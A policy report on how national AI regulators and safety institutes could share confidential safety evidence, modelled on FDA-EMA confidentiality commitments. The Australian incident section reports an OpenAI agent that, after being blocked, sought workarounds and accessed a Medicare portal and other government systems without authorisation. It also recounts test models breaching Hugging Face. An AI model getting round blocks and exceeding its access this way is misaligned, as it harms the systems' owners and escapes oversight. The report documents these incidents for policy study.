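# Sharing confidential AI safety evidence between national regulators and safety institutes

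## What safety evidence authorities hold and why they would share it

Companies that develop advanced AI models give governments unpublished information about the models' safety. They give some of it to regulators because the law requires it, and some to government testing bodies voluntarily. Safety evidence here means test results, risk reports, incident reports, access to the models, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

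Only a few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models, but people use these models almost everywhere. An authority in one country (the sending authority) may therefore hold evidence that its counterpart in another (the receiving authority) needs and cannot otherwise get. Whether the sending authority can share this evidence depends on secrecy law, what it promised the developer, and politics. Regulators of drugs, mergers, banks and aircraft have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their solutions are the obvious ones for AI authorities to copy.

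### Kinds of safety evidence

The least sensitive evidence is the published summary, often a "system card" that a developer releases alongside a model. It describes the tests and gives headline results, but usually omits details that outsiders need to interpret and check a score, such as the questions, the settings and the number of attempts. A full risk report adds the weaknesses that testers found, the state of the safeguards and the reasoning behind the decision to release. If it leaked, competitors would learn about an unreleased product and attackers would see which defences are weak.

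Raw test transcripts record everything testers typed and each step the model took in reply. An authority needs them to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test. But a transcript in which a model gives competent help with a pathogen or a cyberattack is dangerous whoever owns it. If the test questions leak, a later model may also be trained on them, and the test would then measure very little.

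Access to the model is even more sensitive. Testers sometimes receive a model before its release, or a version with its safeguards removed, so that they can measure what it could do if somebody bypassed its refusals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers store and share AI models and data. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*, these were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger pre-release model, both running with reduced cyber refusals, meaning that OpenAI had made them less likely to decline to help with hacking. Anyone who stole the login details for such a model would have a working hacking tool, whereas a stolen report would only describe one. Testers normally reach the model over a connection that the developer controls, so an authority can share its findings but often cannot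 pass on the model itself. A foreign counterpart has to get access from the developer.

Incident reports describe what went wrong with a model in testing or in use. Unlike other safety evidence, they often contain a victim's secrets as well as the developer's. A report of a break-in explains how it was done, so others could use it to repeat the attack until the victim repairs the fault.

Lawyers sort much of this material into two categories, confidential commercial information and trade secrets. Confidential commercial information is private business information whose release could harm its owner, such as a launch date or an unpublished test result. Trade secrets are a narrower category that the law usually protects better. They consist of valuable secret know-how about how something works or is made, such as a training method or the design of a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The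 definitions vary between legal systems. US drug regulation limits trade secrets to know-how directly linked to making a product, whereas the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets covers almost any business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The same risk report can therefore be a trade secret under the EU directive but only confidential commercial information under the US rule. Neither category fits the pathogen transcript well, because its release would harm the public and hardly affect the developer.

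### Regulators, institutes and security agencies

The authorities that hold this evidence have different powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the 2024 EU AI Act. It can demand documents and access to a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office.

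AI safety institutes test advanced models and study their risks, usually without any power to regulate. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before public release, but it cannot compel a company to share anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that only legislation could change this. According to Australia's Department of Finance, a July 2025 memorandum of understanding between the British government and OpenAI includes sharing the company's technical information with UK AISI, but it does not bind either side. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards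 and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and its work with developers began with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. About ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar bodies, many of which meet in an international network.

A regulator that can force a company to hand over documents normally has a legal duty to keep them secret, so it needs a legal gateway, a provision that permits disclosure, before it can share them. An institute without that power may be under a looser statute or none, but it has more to lose from sharing, because a developer that feels betrayed can stop cooperating.

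Cyber security agencies and police forces also hold safety evidence, because evidence of incidents often reaches them first. In the Hugging Face case, somebody alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### An incident in Australia with its evidence in California

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, it looked for workarounds and got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. It read files without permission and wrote others to an internal server, as Anthony Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*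 (2026), since the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament, to reconstruct how the evidence reached the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to receive security tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

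Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness with the help of penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its faults, and reported it the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. In *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, Hashim (2026) dates the first technical exchange between the company and officials to 22 September, the day before Albanese made the matter public. He also notes that OpenAI's chief executive met Marles on 1 September, apparently without mentioning the incident.

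The known recipients are therefore all Australian, and the body responsible for AI safety was among the last to receive the record. It is not clear whether CAISI or any other American authority had it earlier, since neither Hashim nor Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, mentions one. They also do not report whether Australian investigators obtained the agent's own logs or only the company's description of them.

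OpenAI acknowledged unauthorised access at Services Australia, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. It judged that a fourth episode, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access" (quoted by Smalley and Greig). According to Information Age's timeline, however, the same agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data there. The two descriptions may be compatible, but an Australian official could settle the dispute only with the full record, which OpenAI holds. On 2 October, ABC News reported a further intrusion in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

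Sharing between authorities can only begin once a developer has told one of them. Better sharing between governments would not have helped for the first eight weeks because, as far as anyone has shown, OpenAI itself had not yet found the intrusion. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face episode, when neither it nor, apparently, OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks before. Whether better sharing would have helped from 12 August to 10 September depends on whether some other authority had the report, and nothing suggests that one did. OpenAI later explained that it had held off reporting the intrusion because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should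 disclose such events.

Australia has since moved to gather its own evidence. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in the country. It also reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee the company would support mandatory incident reporting. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, one of which asks it to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that no such duty exists yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*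 (2026) reported that the government released the recommendations but withheld the findings, so Australia now holds confidential evidence about an AI incident that other governments might want to see.

### The case for sharing

Other countries are in Australia's position. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but had not named them by late September. A government cannot find out from public sources whether any of them is on its territory. If an authority in the developer's home country knows, a confidential channel would be the quickest way to ask.

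Sharing would also save repeated work. Institutes that want to know whether the same model can help an amateur make a weapon must each negotiate access, build tests and find scarce specialists. Their results should now be easier to compare, because several institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. Small authorities stand to gain the most. Developers have strong commercial reasons to give the US or UK early access, but little reason to give it to a country with a small market, whose institute must then rely on published summaries or on what foreign colleagues tell it.

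### The case for holding back

Each additional copy of the evidence is another place it can leak from. This concern isn't based on a record of careless institutes, and one known theft was from a developer. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes how a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. Governments also disclose documents lawfully. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), has released emails from OpenAI to officials under the country's freedom of information law. The emails concerned plans for an announcement event, so their release can't have done much harm. But somebody could request a risk report under the same law, and a developer in San Francisco is unlikely to know which foreign disclosure laws would apply to its files.

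The more serious worry for institutes is losing developers' trust. If a company gives UK AISI transcripts in confidence and later finds that they have reached a third country, it will send less next time, and the institute can't compel it to send more. This concern is weaker for regulators with legal powers to demand material, and weaker for findings than for raw material. It also applies only if the developer objects to the sharing, which an authority can't know without asking.

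Governments may also keep evidence to themselves for national advantage, because early knowledge of what a model can do, especially in hacking, is useful to intelligence services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Promising confidentiality would not have met this objection, since Washington's concern was apparently about who saw the models first.

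### Three questions about any transfer

If UK AISI held transcripts of a model breaking out of its test environment and Australia's institute asked to see them, the decision would depend on three questions.

Before sharing safety evidence, British officials would need to know whether a statute, a contract or a promise to the developer forbids disclosure and, if so, whether a legal gateway allows it anyway.

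Australian officials would have to say whether they could keep the transcripts secret, or whether freedom of information law, parliament or the courts could force their disclosure. Regulators in other fields often address this in a confidentiality commitment, a written statement that the receiving authority can and will protect what it gets. The officials' answer would also have to cover onward disclosure, which means passing the evidence to another body, such as a police force or a third government.

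A developer's written consent, which lawyers also call a waiver, can often allow an authority to share evidence that a statute would otherwise protect from disclosure. A developer is more likely to consent if it believes the receiver can keep the evidence confidential.

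## How the FDA and the EMA exchange confidential drug files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, have sent each other unpublished files since 2003. Companies often ask both agencies to approve the same drug using the same trial data, so each agency regularly holds evidence that the other could use. US law determines what the FDA may send, and two signed confidentiality commitments cover what happens to the files afterwards.

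### The gateway for commercial information

Section 20.89 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), requires the FDA to treat communications with foreign officials like communications with any member of the public, unless an exception applies. Under a separate rule, once the FDA has given a record to one member of the public, it must make that record available to everyone. Without an exception, sending a company's file to a European regulator would therefore require the FDA to make it available to the company's competitors too.

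In November 1993, the FDA created an exception that, according to The Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*, covered unpublished information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of products. The rule, which FindLaw listed as current in January 2025, sets two conditions for sending confidential commercial information abroad.

The foreign agency must supply a written statement showing that it has the legal authority to protect confidential information. It must also commit in writing not to release anything it receives unless the sponsor (the company behind the product application) gives written permission or the FDA confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential.

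The FDA's Commissioner, or an official acting for the Commissioner, must then make at least one of three findings. The first is that the sponsor has authorised the disclosure in writing. The second is that giving the foreign government information about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation, would serve public health. The third applies to foreign scientists who visit the FDA for a joint review or long-term training. They must sign a confidentiality promise and declare that they have no disqualifying financial interest, and the FDA keeps physical control of the documents.

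The FDA can lawfully send a company's confidential commercial information abroad without the company's permission if it finds that doing so serves public health. That finding requires neither an emergency nor any sign that the product is dangerous. But when the FDA extended the rule to international organisations, it wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that "in almost all instances" it expected to share information with them only with the submitter's consent.

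That extension followed an epidemic of kidney failure in Haiti that killed nearly 90 children. Investigators traced it to contaminated liquid paracetamol made there. The FDA helped the Haitian government by inspecting the manufacturer and testing samples, and wrote an inspection report that contained some confidential commercial information. The Pan American Health Organization, which was assisting Haiti's health ministry, asked for the report, but the FDA could not send it because the exception covered foreign governments and not international organisations. The FDA provided the information only after learning that others had already made it public. Drug companies and a trade association opposed the extension, and some doubted that international organisations needed confidential information.

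Section 20.89 covers foreign officials who "perform counterpart functions" to the FDA. An AI authority that copied the rule could run into a similar problem, because an AI safety institute may not perform the same function as a regulator such as the EU AI Office.

### Trade secrets and the Commissioner's certificate

Under Section 20.89, the FDA can send a foreign government trade secrets about manufacturing methods and processes only if the company that submitted them expressly authorises it in writing. Visiting scientists may also see them where a joint review or training makes it necessary.

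The exclusion mattered most for factory inspections, because a useful inspection report describes how the factory makes the drug. In June 2016 the FDA was still blacking out parts of its reports before sharing them with Europeans. The missing passages could have helped European inspectors judge whether a manufacturing fault endangered patients, according to NovaMedica (2016).

By then Congress had added a second legal route. Section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21*), added in July 2012, lets the US health secretary send trade secrets to a foreign government after certifying that it has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. The secretary can delegate this decision to the FDA Commissioner but to no one lower. Because the ability must be "demonstrated", the FDA has to look at how the foreign authority behaves as well as at its secrecy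 law. The foreign government must also promise in writing to protect the information until the sponsor permits its release or the secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

Even with a certified government, the FDA can share trade secrets in only two situations. It can share information about a facility inspection if the government has the authority to obtain that information by other means and agrees to use it only for civil regulatory purposes. It can share other trade secrets as part of an investigation, or to alert the government that one may be needed, when the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA therefore normally doesn't share the description of a manufacturing process in an ordinary drug application unless the company agrees.

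Many AI institutes would struggle to meet the condition on inspections, which lets the FDA share trade secrets only if the foreign regulator could have demanded them itself. UK AISI has no such power, so a similar rule for AI would deny it trade secrets from routine inspections, however well it protected them. It could still receive an alert about a dangerous model.

The FDA Commissioner decides which foreign governments to trust with confidential files, and lower officials approve each release. In FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019), the acting Commissioner gave the power to release trade secrets to the directors of 20 offices and their deputies. The equivalent list for other confidential material, in FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020), has 96 entries. These officials can tell their staff to send a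 file but can't delegate the power to approve it. Because the agency's leaders don't have to approve each exchange, the process is fast enough for weekly use.

### From the 2003 arrangement to the 2017 commitments

The European Commission, the EMA and the FDA signed their first confidentiality arrangement on 12 September 2003 (EMA, *20 years EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation*, 2023). It let them exchange commercially confidential information about their regulatory and scientific work. The Commission's health directorate and the FDA exchanged further letters in June 2005.

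The EMA and the FDA exchanged confidentiality commitments in September 2010, for an indefinite period. In its letter, which the FDA publishes as *EMA Europe*, the EMA promised not to disclose the FDA's information without the FDA's agreement, unless the European Court of Justice required otherwise. The FDA made a matching promise without the exception for the court.

These arrangements cover every stage of a drug's life. EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* lists applications for approval and for scientific advice, plans for testing medicines in children, inspection plans and reports, and data on side effects. Before 2017, however, the FDA could not routinely share trade secrets. The 2012 statute did not immediately lift this limit because the Commissioner first had to certify the European recipients. NovaMedica reported that in 2016 the staff of Dara Corrigan, a senior FDA official, were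 still assessing how well EU member states could keep secrets.

The FDA certified the EMA and the health directorate in August 2017, alongside new commitments, five years after Congress had allowed it. Earlier that year, the EU and the US had agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections, which is difficult if key passages are missing from the reports they exchange. EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced that the FDA could now share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. The 2017 texts replaced the earlier letters for drugs, but the letters still govern other products.

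### What the European bodies certify

The European side's text, which the FDA publishes, opens with the FDA's legal authority to share and the Commissioner's certification of the EMA and the health directorate, DG SANTE. The two bodies acknowledge that disclosing the information publicly could "seriously jeopardize" further cooperation. A rule on marking follows: the FDA will tell them that information is non-public when it shares it. They then certify six things:

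1. They have the authority to keep the FDA's information from the public, so far as it falls under the exceptions in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, as the EU's Court of Justice interprets them.
2. If somebody requests the information, they will in good faith rely on any appropriate exception to refuse.
3. They may not need to refuse if they hold the sponsor's written permission, or if the FDA Commissioner has declared a relevant public health emergency.
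4. They have the authority to obtain trade secrets about factory inspections by other means, and will use the FDA's copy only for civil and administrative regulation.
5. They will tell the FDA promptly if a court or a parliamentary inquiry tries to obtain the information, so far as this does not harm the proceedings. They will ask the court or parliament for permission to do so. If they have to hand the information over, they will try to ensure that it does not become public.
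6. They will tell the FDA promptly about any change in EU law, policy or procedure that would affect their ability to keep these promises.

The third and fourth clauses closely follow the conditions in section 708(c), and without them the FDA could not lawfully have sent trade secrets. The fifth gives the FDA a chance to object before a disclosure but no right to prevent it.

A further passage limits who else may receive the FDA's information. The EMA and DG SANTE may share it with each other, and with a regulator in an EU member state if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. Until a regulator has such an arrangement, the EMA may continue to send it material that contains no trade secrets, under its existing cooperation agreements with national regulators. Whenever the EMA or DG SANTE passes on trade secrets, it must promptly inform the FDA and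 tell the national regulator what is being shared.

The parties also declare that they do not intend the text "to create rights and obligations under international or other law", so the FDA could not sue the EMA for breaking its promise. The disclaimer probably made signing easier. In 2000 the FDA reported in the Federal Register that some foreign agencies had been reluctant to sign such statements even for draft regulations, because they were unsure which official had the authority to sign and whether signing would create an international agreement that needed legislation. The FDA stopped requiring signed promises for its own drafts but still required them for companies' information.

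A confidentiality commitment doesn't require either agency to send anything. According to FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing*, the FDA must have a commitment in place before it shares non-public information, but it can still refuse any request.

### How far EU access law allows the EMA to refuse

The EMA can keep its promise of confidentiality only where Regulation 1049/2001 gives it grounds to refuse a request for documents. Article 4 protects, among other things, international relations, privacy, commercial interests, the purpose of inspections, and an institution's internal decision-making. An overriding public interest in disclosure removes the protection for commercial interests and inspections, but not for international relations.

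EU officials can withhold a document that carries the FDA's marking only if they find that an exception covers that particular document. A person whose request they refuse can ask them to reconsider and then go to court, and the notes to the 2017 text expressly preserve both steps. The court might read an exception more narrowly than the EMA did when it accepted the file.

The 2017 wording is weaker than the 2010 wording in one respect. The 2010 letter contained an unqualified promise not to disclose without the FDA's agreement and relied on Article 4(1)(a), which covers international relations. The 2017 text promises only good-faith reliance on whichever exceptions are appropriate. The FDA therefore accepted a more qualified promise just as it began to send more sensitive material. Both texts rest on the same 2001 regulation, so the newer wording may simply be more accurate about what EU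 bodies can guarantee. DG GROWTH, the Commission's department for industry, has made a still weaker commitment to the FDA. It undertook to take into account, when weighing the public interest in international relations, that the FDA considers confidentiality critical.

Requests for the EMA's documents are common. In 2020 the agency released 110,995 pages in response to them, down from 318,013 the year before, according to Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip* (2021). It seems to apply commercial confidentiality sparingly. The EMA told Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, that in the first year of one of its publication policies it had redacted about one page in 10,000 on commercial grounds. Prescrire reports that drug companies have gone to the European courts to stop some releases. These figures and cases concern EMA documents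 in general, and do not show that the agency has ever released an FDA file against the FDA's wishes. But they show that a promise to rely on "appropriate" exceptions leaves the EMA to decide what to withhold. The EU AI Office will face the same decisions, because it is part of the Commission and the same regulation covers its files.

In return, the FDA made a firmer promise in the text it signed in 2017. It will not disclose European information publicly without written authorisation from the owner, or a statement from the EMA or DG SANTE that the information is no longer confidential. For personal data, it needs the authorisation of the individual concerned.

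Section 708(b), the companion to the trade-secret gateway, lets the FDA withhold certain drug information it receives from foreign agencies when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. This exemption lasts at most 36 months unless the written agreement specifies a period. The 2017 text specifies none, so the 36-month limit presumably applies, after which the FDA has to rely on the Act's ordinary exemptions. Section 708 does not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress or from a US court that orders its disclosure.

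### What happens after a leak

No court enforces the commitments, so the main sanction is that the other side may stop sending files. The FDA's staff instructions, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), set out how this works. Their broad definition of a leak includes a cyberattack on the foreign authority and a foreign official passing a file to a colleague in a unit that the commitment does not name.

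FDA staff first decide whether to halt sharing with that authority while they investigate. They ask the authority to have the recipient destroy or return the copies and confirm this in writing. If a company's information was disclosed, they also ask the authority to notify the company, without naming the employee responsible or the person who received the file. A company that wants those names must ask the FDA, whose staff must first consult the agency's lawyers and internal investigators.

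The FDA records each leak in an internal tracker, which also lists the partner authority's standing: positive, previous disclosures, or not sharing. In serious cases, officials may propose ending the confidentiality commitment. The tracker isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how often leaks happen or whether the FDA has ever cut off a European partner.

According to the instructions, foreign authorities have committed to reporting a breach within one day of discovering it. The 2017 European text contains no such deadline. FDA staff face a stronger deterrent, because US law allows criminal penalties for improper disclosure and the owner of the information may sue the agency and its employees for damages.

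### Clusters, liaison officials and requests

Most of the regular exchange takes place in "clusters", standing groups of specialists from two or more regulators who meet on one topic, usually online. The first, on cancer medicines, dates from 2004. The EMA counted 31 clusters in 2023, and its *Cluster activities* listed 29 in July 2026, on subjects from vaccines to veterinary medicines. Seven of the 29 meet every month.

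Under the confidentiality commitments, members of the drug safety cluster share assessments of emerging risks and warn each other of regulatory action before they announce it. Without this warning, a regulator could learn of a withdrawal from the press and have to answer questions from doctors and patients without having seen the evidence. Under the cluster's terms of reference, EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster*, members write only agendas and short action points, and bring existing assessment reports to the discussion where they help.

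Canadian and Japanese regulators also belong to this group. No single treaty covers all four members, and confidentiality rests on commitments between each pair of them. Four members make six pairs, and a fifth would add four more. This favours small groups whose members already trust each other. The cluster on medicines for children grew slowly. The EMA and the FDA started its monthly calls in August 2007, and regulators from Japan joined in 2009, Canada in 2010 and Australia in 2014, according to *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products*.

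Each agency has also regularly posted a liaison official to the other since 2009. In DIA Global Forum's *Proceedings*, Sandra Kweder, who held the FDA's post in 2018, described the two liaisons as "embedded in each other's agencies". Outside the clusters, the FDA's drug centre answers individual requests from foreign regulators and sometimes sends them information without being asked.

Published counts measure only part of this work. The children's cluster, for example, had produced 15 nonbinding joint commentaries on companies' plans when Citeline published *Oncology Benefits Most From EMA-FDA Pediatrics 'Cluster' Informal Advice*. That count excludes the files that members read to write the commentaries.

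The most detailed study concerns inspections of clinical trials, on which the agencies have cooperated since 2009. *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* (Ayalew, Ning and colleagues, 2022) used meeting agendas and lists of exchanged documents to identify drugs for which a company had submitted the same trial data to both agencies. It found 55 suitable applications between September 2009 and December 2015, for which the agencies had carried out 433 inspections in 47 countries.

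Both agencies inspected the same 43 sites, 15 jointly and 28 at separate times despite their agreement to share findings. The other 347 inspections were at sites that only one agency visited, so by exchanging reports each could learn about trials it had not checked itself. Different application dates, deadlines and choices of site made it harder to coordinate.

The two agencies took similar times from receiving an application to finishing the inspection reports, with a median of 232 days at the FDA and 204 at the EMA. Ayalew and colleagues, who work for the two agencies, concluded that this supported further cooperation. But they had no comparison with the years before 2009, and they did not examine whether a shared document changed a decision or made an inspection unnecessary. The study shows that the exchange became routine under the older letters, before the FDA could send trade secrets,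 but it can't show how much the exchange improved drug safety.

### An inspection report for Lithuania

Suppose FDA inspectors find contamination in a factory that supplies an antibiotic to both the United States and Lithuania. Their report describes the faulty mixing step in enough detail to reveal a trade secret. Lithuania's State Medicines Control Agency asks for the report to decide whether the batches on the Lithuanian market are safe.

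Under section 20.89, the FDA could send a redacted version of the report after finding that this would serve public health. Lithuanian regulators would learn that the factory had a contamination problem, but might not learn whether the contamination could have reached the finished tablets. The FDA has to use section 708(c) to send the full report without the manufacturer's permission.

The EMA's certification does not cover Lithuania. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reports that when the agencies announced the 2017 commitments, the FDA said it also had to sign a separate commitment with each EU country before it could send unredacted reports to national inspectors. The FDA planned to use the EMA text as a template and expected to finish the agreements quickly. Its published commitment with the Lithuanian agency follows this model, including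 the Commissioner's certification for trade secrets. So does the FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment from Health Directorate*, which covers Luxembourg.

FDA officials then check the two conditions for inspection information. The Lithuanian agency must have the authority to obtain the details by other means, and it must use them only for civil regulatory purposes. It could use the report to hold back a batch or send its own inspectors, but could not give it to prosecutors for a criminal case against the factory's managers. An official on the FDA's trade-secret list, such as the director of the Office of Manufacturing Quality, approves the release, and staff mark the report as non-public and send it. Section 708(c) does not require the FDA to ask the manufacturer.

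The EMA could also pass the report to the Lithuanians. It would then have to tell the FDA promptly that it had done so, and warn the Lithuanians that the report contained trade secrets.

If a journalist in Vilnius asked for the report, the Lithuanian agency would answer under Lithuanian law, because Regulation 1049/2001 applies to EU bodies, not national authorities. This helps explain why the FDA assessed the member states separately. If the Latvian regulator wanted a copy, the Lithuanian agency could not simply forward its own, because FDA staff would count that as an unauthorised disclosure. The Latvian regulator would have to ask the FDA or the EMA.

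The manufacturer can avoid most of these steps by supplying the report directly. The EMA already encourages companies to submit FDA inspection reports with their applications, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But manufacturers are most likely to supply favourable reports, and the Lithuanian agency needs this one because it is unfavourable.

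## What AI authorities may send abroad and can keep secret

Like the FDA and the EMA, AI authorities need legal power both to send a company's secrets abroad and to refuse public requests for what they receive. The EU AI Office has legal power to send evidence abroad but appears never to have used it. CAISI seems to have no such power. UK AISI has no statute of its own, so it is freer than either to send evidence, but it would have more difficulty showing a foreign partner that it can keep secrets.

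### The EU's gateway for foreign regulators

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Developers also send the AI Office evidence under the Code of Practice, a 2025 document that they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer that releases one of the most capable models gives the AI Office a model report covering its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it. If it publishes a summary, it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything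 that would weaken the safeguards. The Code sets no terms for passing a model report to a foreign authority, so the Act's confidentiality rules apply.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code (Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*). They may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

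Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (non-EU countries). The exchange must be necessary and comply with any relevant international or trade agreement. The two sides must also already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an "adequate level of confidentiality". The paragraph has no separate rule for trade secrets and does not require the developer's consent. On its wording, the AI Office could send a foreign regulator material that the FDA could send only in the narrow circumstances of section 708(c).

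It is less clear whether the AI Office could send anything to an AI safety institute. UK AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate anyone. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, has an almost identical clause, but it covers "relevant authorities" of third countries, according to the unofficial copy published by Springlex (2024). Because the EU adopted both laws in 2024, a court could infer that the narrower word in the AI Act was deliberate. The Commission could reply that an institute that tests models for its government does some of the same work as the AI Office. The passage on confidentiality in the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 167*, gives that argument little support because it refers only to cooperation between authorities at EU and national level.

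What counts as a guarantee is also somewhat unclear. The commitments between the FDA and the EMA expressly create no legal obligations, but the EU accepts them as sufficient for drug files, so the Commission could presumably accept a similar text for AI. There is no public sign that the Commission or any member state has made an arrangement under paragraph 5.

Paragraph 4 may help in an emergency. Under it, the confidentiality duties do not affect the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The paragraph creates no new rights, and "cross-border cooperation" may mean only cooperation between member states. Still, if the AI Office learned of an imminent danger, it could cite the paragraph when warning a foreign government in general terms.

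The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Office may use the information it collects under these new powers only for the purposes of the Act. A foreign institute's research is not obviously one of those purposes, so evidence about a chatbot may be harder to send abroad than evidence about the model underneath it.

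The second set governs how the Commission evaluates models and prepares fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can order the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. Outside experts it appoints must accept the duties in Article 78 and follow security protocols. The regulation has no provision on foreign authorities. It also does not limit experts by nationality, so a British or American specialist could see the evidence, much as the FDA's visiting scientists do, but could not pass it to their government.

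The AI Office can refuse public requests for a file from a foreign authority only where an exception in Regulation 1049/2001 applies, as at the EMA. It may find it harder to refuse the developer, because a company that faces a fine has a right to see the Commission's file. The 2026 rules exclude from this right confidential documents of the Commission, national authorities and "other competent authorities", a term that might include a foreign institute, but the Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. It can limit access to unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and experts, who must not pass them on, and in exceptional cases it can withhold parts even from them.

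### CAISI and the Trade Secrets Act

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The Act covers more than trade secrets, including information about a company's processes, operations and finances. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

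In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law and rests on a power granted by Congress. The FDA's section 20.89 is meant to provide that authority for drug files. CAISI seems to have no equivalent, and it could not create a gateway simply by signing a memorandum with a foreign institute. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may by statute cooperate with other governments on standards, but a court would probably not read that as permission to disclose a company's secrets. Congress has created gateways for other agencies, including a 2006 law that lets the Federal Trade Commission share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies that promise to protect them.

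What CAISI can keep secret can also depend on the form of its agreements with developers. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The law governing these agreements forbids the laboratory from disclosing the company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and lets it withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST described its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, so those protections may not apply to them.

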